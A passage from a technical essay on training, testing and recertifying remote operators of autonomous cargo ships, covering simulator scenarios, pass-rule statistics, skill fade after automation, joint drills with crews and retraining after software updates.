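| False alarm | An alert gives visibility as 0.9 miles while a buoy 1.8 miles away is plainly in view | Checks a second source within a minute and explains the decision |
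| Link failure | The candidate is steering by hand in fog when the link delay climbs from 180 to 600 milliseconds | Steadies the ship and orders the fallback state before the delay reaches 500, clear of a nearby yacht |
| Fallback beats takeover | In open water with little tide, the camera freezes, the radar becomes doubtful and the system asks for a takeover | Orders the ship to hold position within 2 minutes and tells the master |

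In the silent breach, the three minutes allowed for noticing come from the ship's limits. If visibility falls by a tenth of a mile a minute, it takes five minutes to drop from 1 mile, where collision avoidance leaves its ODD, to 0.5 miles, where even the operator may no longer steer. An operator who takes three minutes to notice has two left to take control and slow to 8 knots. The other time limits should come from the ship's time budget in the same way. Wróbel and colleagues hope their survey of captains will help people design simulator exercises, and its stories of stressful calls could well do so. But times recalled from memory make poor pass marks, and measurements from the ship's validation trials would be better.

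#### What each part is for

The spoken test identifies candidates who handle ships well but do not know this ship. Most questions should combine two conditions, such as "One radar has failed and visibility is 1.5 miles. Who should be steering?" The right answer is the operator, because autonomous steering with one radar requires visibility of at least 2 miles. A candidate can pass by memorising the one-page extract of the limits, so the examiner should change the figures in the questions every time. One question should show a situation the documents do not cover, such as a picture of a dive boat. A candidate who replies that all limits are satisfied is relying on the list instead of judging the situation.

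The silent breach matters most, because the candidate gets no alert that the test has begun. Most people are also likely to fail it, judging by the 42 navigators who missed the compass. The easiest way to pass without being competent is to be more careful than usual during the test. A candidate who knows that a fault is coming will compare the buoy with the camera every two minutes, and may never do so again. For this reason, the Newcastle researchers suspect that even their low figure overstates how well real watchkeepers perform. The company can reduce the problem by telling operators beforehand that some practice sessions count as tests, then hiding the run among ordinary sessions.

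The false alarm is meant to identify candidates who take over only because they have worked out that this is usually the right answer in an examination. Candidates fail this run if they never compare the alert with anything else, but not simply for taking over as a precaution. Someone who ignores all alerts could pass by accident if they happened to glance at the buoy, but they would fail the run with the frozen camera.

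In the link failure, the candidate has to watch the delay while dealing with the yacht. Without the yacht, a candidate could pass by watching only the delay figure and ignoring the sea. The last run tests the decision to leave the controls alone. This is hard for a proud ship handler, but a timid one could pass by stopping the ship at the first sign of trouble. The silent breach therefore takes place in a fairway with another ship close behind, where stopping is the wrong choice.

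No fixed habit works in every run. An operator who always takes over fails in the run with the frozen camera, one who always stops fails in the fairway, and one who waits for an alert fails in the fog.

#### Measuring control after the transfer

Closest distance can mislead if it is the only measure of a candidate's performance, even though it is a number that everyone understands. If the simulated trawler turns away, a clumsy candidate gets a good score, so the trawler should hold its course. A candidate could also score well by swinging the ship wildly across the fairway to keep clear of the trawler.

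The examiner therefore needs a second measure of how well the candidate controls the ship. One possible test is whether, within a minute of taking control, the candidate has tried the rudder with a small order and brought the ship to within 5° of the chosen heading, without overshooting it by more than 5°. The examiner can get all these figures from the simulator's log. The log should also record when the candidate first looked at the right camera or asked for the right radar range, since a candidate may notice a problem well before acting on it.

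The examiner should say nothing during a run. A question like "Are you happy with the visibility?" alerts the candidate to a possible problem, and noticing it unprompted is the hardest part of the test.

### How much a test can prove

A single run says little about a person. Suppose that a weak operator notices 60% of silent breaches and a strong one 95%, and that each run is independent of the others:

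| Rule for passing | Weak operator passes | Strong operator passes |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 60% | 95% |
| Three out of three | 22% | 86% |
| Four out of five | 34% | 98% |

If the test is a single run, more than half of the weak operators pass. Requiring three perfect runs fails most of them, but it also fails one strong operator in seven. Requiring four successful runs out of five fails fewer strong operators but passes a few more weak ones. The better rule depends on what the company can do with someone who fails. If it can offer more training and another attempt, requiring three perfect runs does little harm.

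Requiring a pass in every part has a similar drawback. A competent candidate with a 95% chance of passing each of the five parts has only a 77% chance of passing them all at the first attempt. It would be fair to let candidates repeat a part they failed, with a new scenario, but the weak operator with a 60% chance of passing on one run has an 84% chance of passing at least once in two attempts. Allowing only one repeat, after further training, seems reasonable, and the first result should stay on file.

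No practical examination could show that an operator is as good as the strong one in this example. To be 95% sure that someone notices at least 95% of silent breaches, an examiner would have to see that person notice 59 in a row. At half an hour each, that would take almost 30 hours in the simulator for one item of the assessment. An assessment can keep out people who are clearly not ready, but evidence that the others are good has to build up over months of watches and practice.

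### What fades when the automation does the work

An operator who passes a test may be less skilled months later. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), and most later discussion starts from her paper. She argued that skills deteriorate when people do not use them, so an expert who has spent a year monitoring a machine may no longer be an expert at controlling it. That person has to take over when something has gone wrong, and the job then needs more skill than usual. She thought knowledge also deteriorates without use, because people recall quickly only what they use often.

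Researchers have measured how well people keep up manual control skills, but mainly in aviation. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice was a better predictor of performance than total experience.

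In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' aircraft handling and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even in those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of flying without automation, such as keeping track of their position without the map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

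The two results are compatible. A pilot's manual control can become measurably less precise and still be good enough, while the ability to work out what is happening declines further. If the same holds at sea, remote operators may lose the ability to recognise a limit before they lose the ability to steer. In that case, companies whose refresher training consists of an hour of ship handling would be leaving out the skill that fades first.

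Both findings come from aviation, however, and the jobs differ. A remote operator has more time than a pilot landing an aircraft, so small losses of precision matter less. But even long-haul pilots occasionally land by hand, while the remote operator of a reliable ship may not steer manually for months. Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement for remote operators. A company could make one cheaply by having operators repeat the same simulator runs at three, six and twelve months.

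As automation improves, operators get less practice at taking over on the job. If collision avoidance leaves its ODD once every 100 hours, an operator who stands 20 hours of watches a week takes over about ten times a year. If engineers improve the system so that it leaves its ODD a tenth as often, the operator takes over about once a year. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training its operators, though a company that bought such a system to save on staff may be reluctant to make that investment.

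Aviation also has a rule that could serve as a model until there are measurements at sea. Pilots generally need to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days to carry passengers. A company could likewise require operators to complete three takeovers in 90 days, at least one of them without an alert, and to make up any shortfall in the simulator. Three would be a convention, as it largely is for pilots, but even a rough rule would be better than having none, provided someone checks that operators meet it.

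Operators can also practise on the real ship. If they steer out of harbour by hand once a week in good conditions, they maintain their manual skills and learn how the ship responds over the real link. But they know about each departure well in advance, so it doesn't train them to recognise when the ship has reached its operating limits. They need unannounced faults to practise that.

### A new ship, and drills with its crew

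Familiarisation should take place "on being assigned" to a ship (II/14.4.2), but the Code does not specify how long it should last. Remote operators should be "fully familiar" with both the ship and the ROC before taking responsibility for a watch (II/14.2.2), which is stricter than requiring them to attend a briefing.

Operators are especially likely to confuse the limits of sister ships. Suppose an operator moves from the cargo ship to an almost identical one whose older radar raises the visibility limit from 1 mile to 1.5 miles. Everything looks the same on the screen, and the operator thinks of the old limit first. A list of the differences is more useful here than a complete manual. Before the first watch, the operator could answer five questions on the differences and perform two takeovers on a simulation of the new ship, one of them using the independent override.

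An operator who switches between the two ships on the same shift has to remember both limits. It is safer to set both limits to 1.5 miles and accept a little more steering by hand.

If a ship has a crew as well as a ROC, the people on board and ashore should train together for emergencies and system failures (II/14.4.1). Even if each side performs well alone, they can fail when they have to act together. For example, the mate on board might see the link alarm and take the wheel while the operator ashore is ordering a turn and does not know why the ship is not responding. A joint drill would show whether they can settle within a few seconds who is steering.

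SOLAS requires ships to hold an emergency steering drill at least every three months. IMO says that drills required of a MASS should extend to the ROC "as appropriate" (II/14.4.2), and this drill seems especially suited to that. The operator could order a small turn and then lose the link without warning, so that the crew has to take over steering from the machinery space. The crew would then hand control back, with each side repeating aloud who has it.

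Because nobody is on board, remote operators drill with other people ashore, such as the backup ROC, the tug company and the local traffic service. They should also take part in security drills under II/12.4.2. A useful security drill would start with an intruder in the ROC's network, because the operator then has to give up a station that seems to be working perfectly.

A drill that goes smoothly was usually too easy. If the company always holds drills on weekday mornings with its best operator, it learns little about how other operators would perform on a Sunday night.

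### Renewing a certificate without touching the controls

Officers have to renew their STCW certificates every five years, usually by showing that they have spent at least 12 months of that time at sea. II/14.5.1 allows remote experience to count instead. This is fair to people who have moved ashore for good, and without it the ROCs would lose their best operators every few years.

Time at a desk is weak evidence of either ability. An operator might supervise a reliable ship for 12 months without taking manual control and still renew the certificate. Sea service is also weak evidence, since nobody checks what the officer did, but a bridge watch at least involves regular contact with the ship and surrounding traffic.

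The paragraph refers to "evidence of remote operational experience", so an administration could ask for something better than a total of hours. It could require a record of each takeover, including the cause, how long the takeover took, and whether an alert prompted it or the operator noticed the problem first. Most of this is already in the ship's log, but the company would have to extract it before deleting the log.

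Such a record is most useful for showing what an operator has not done lately, so that the next simulator session can include it. It should not be used to rank operators. Operators who get credit for takeovers might start to perform unnecessary ones, and those who look after a difficult stretch of coast will have more takeovers than their colleagues whatever they do.

### After an update

A software update can immediately make a competent operator's knowledge of the operating limits out of date. If an update changes the visibility limit for collision avoidance from 1 mile to 1.5 miles, everyone who learned the old figure now has it wrong, and the most experienced operators will be the most sure of it.

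After such a change, the Code calls for a review of the ConOps (II/8.2.5) and, if the ConOps changes, of the risk assessment (II/6.4.2), but neither paragraph mentions retraining. Familiarisation is due when an operator is assigned to a ship. A software change is not a new assignment, so it does not trigger familiarisation for an operator who has been on the same ship for two years. The company's procedures therefore have to provide for retraining after software changes.

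The UK framework comes closer. Under items 5.06 and 5.07, operators follow the procedures for updates and record the software version, and under item 4.02 of the *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework* for the management level, they coordinate the risk assessment of updates. But an operator can write down "version 4.2" correctly without knowing what is different about it. Every update should therefore come with a plain answer to two questions: whether any limit has changed, and whether anything about taking control has changed. The retraining follows from the answers:

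| What the update changes | Example | Before the next watch |
|---|---|---|
| Neither limits nor takeover | A faster chart display | Read a short notice |
| A limit | Visibility limit now 1.5 miles instead of 1 | Answer questions on the new limit and what follows from it |
| The way to take control | Takeover button moved, or a new confirmation step | Perform several takeovers with the new version |
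| The system's behaviour, in ways nobody can fully list | A retrained model for detecting boats | Simulator runs with known difficult scenes, and closer supervision for the first weeks |

The last row is the hardest, because a new version of a learned model may have lost an ability without the supplier knowing. Running the old and new versions on the same recorded scenes would reveal some of the differences. Operators should see those scenes too, especially the ones where the new version does worse.

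People under pressure tend to fall back on what they learned first, so one correct answer on the morning after the update is weak evidence that an operator has replaced the old figure with the new one. The supervisor should ask again a week later, in the middle of a watch.

Engineers sometimes have to restore the previous software version after a problem, which brings back the old operating limits. Operators who have just learned the new limits need to be told at once. A company may also update its ships one at a time, so for a few weeks an operator may be monitoring two ships with different limits. The display should therefore show each ship's current limit beside the measured value, such as visibility, and not just the version number.
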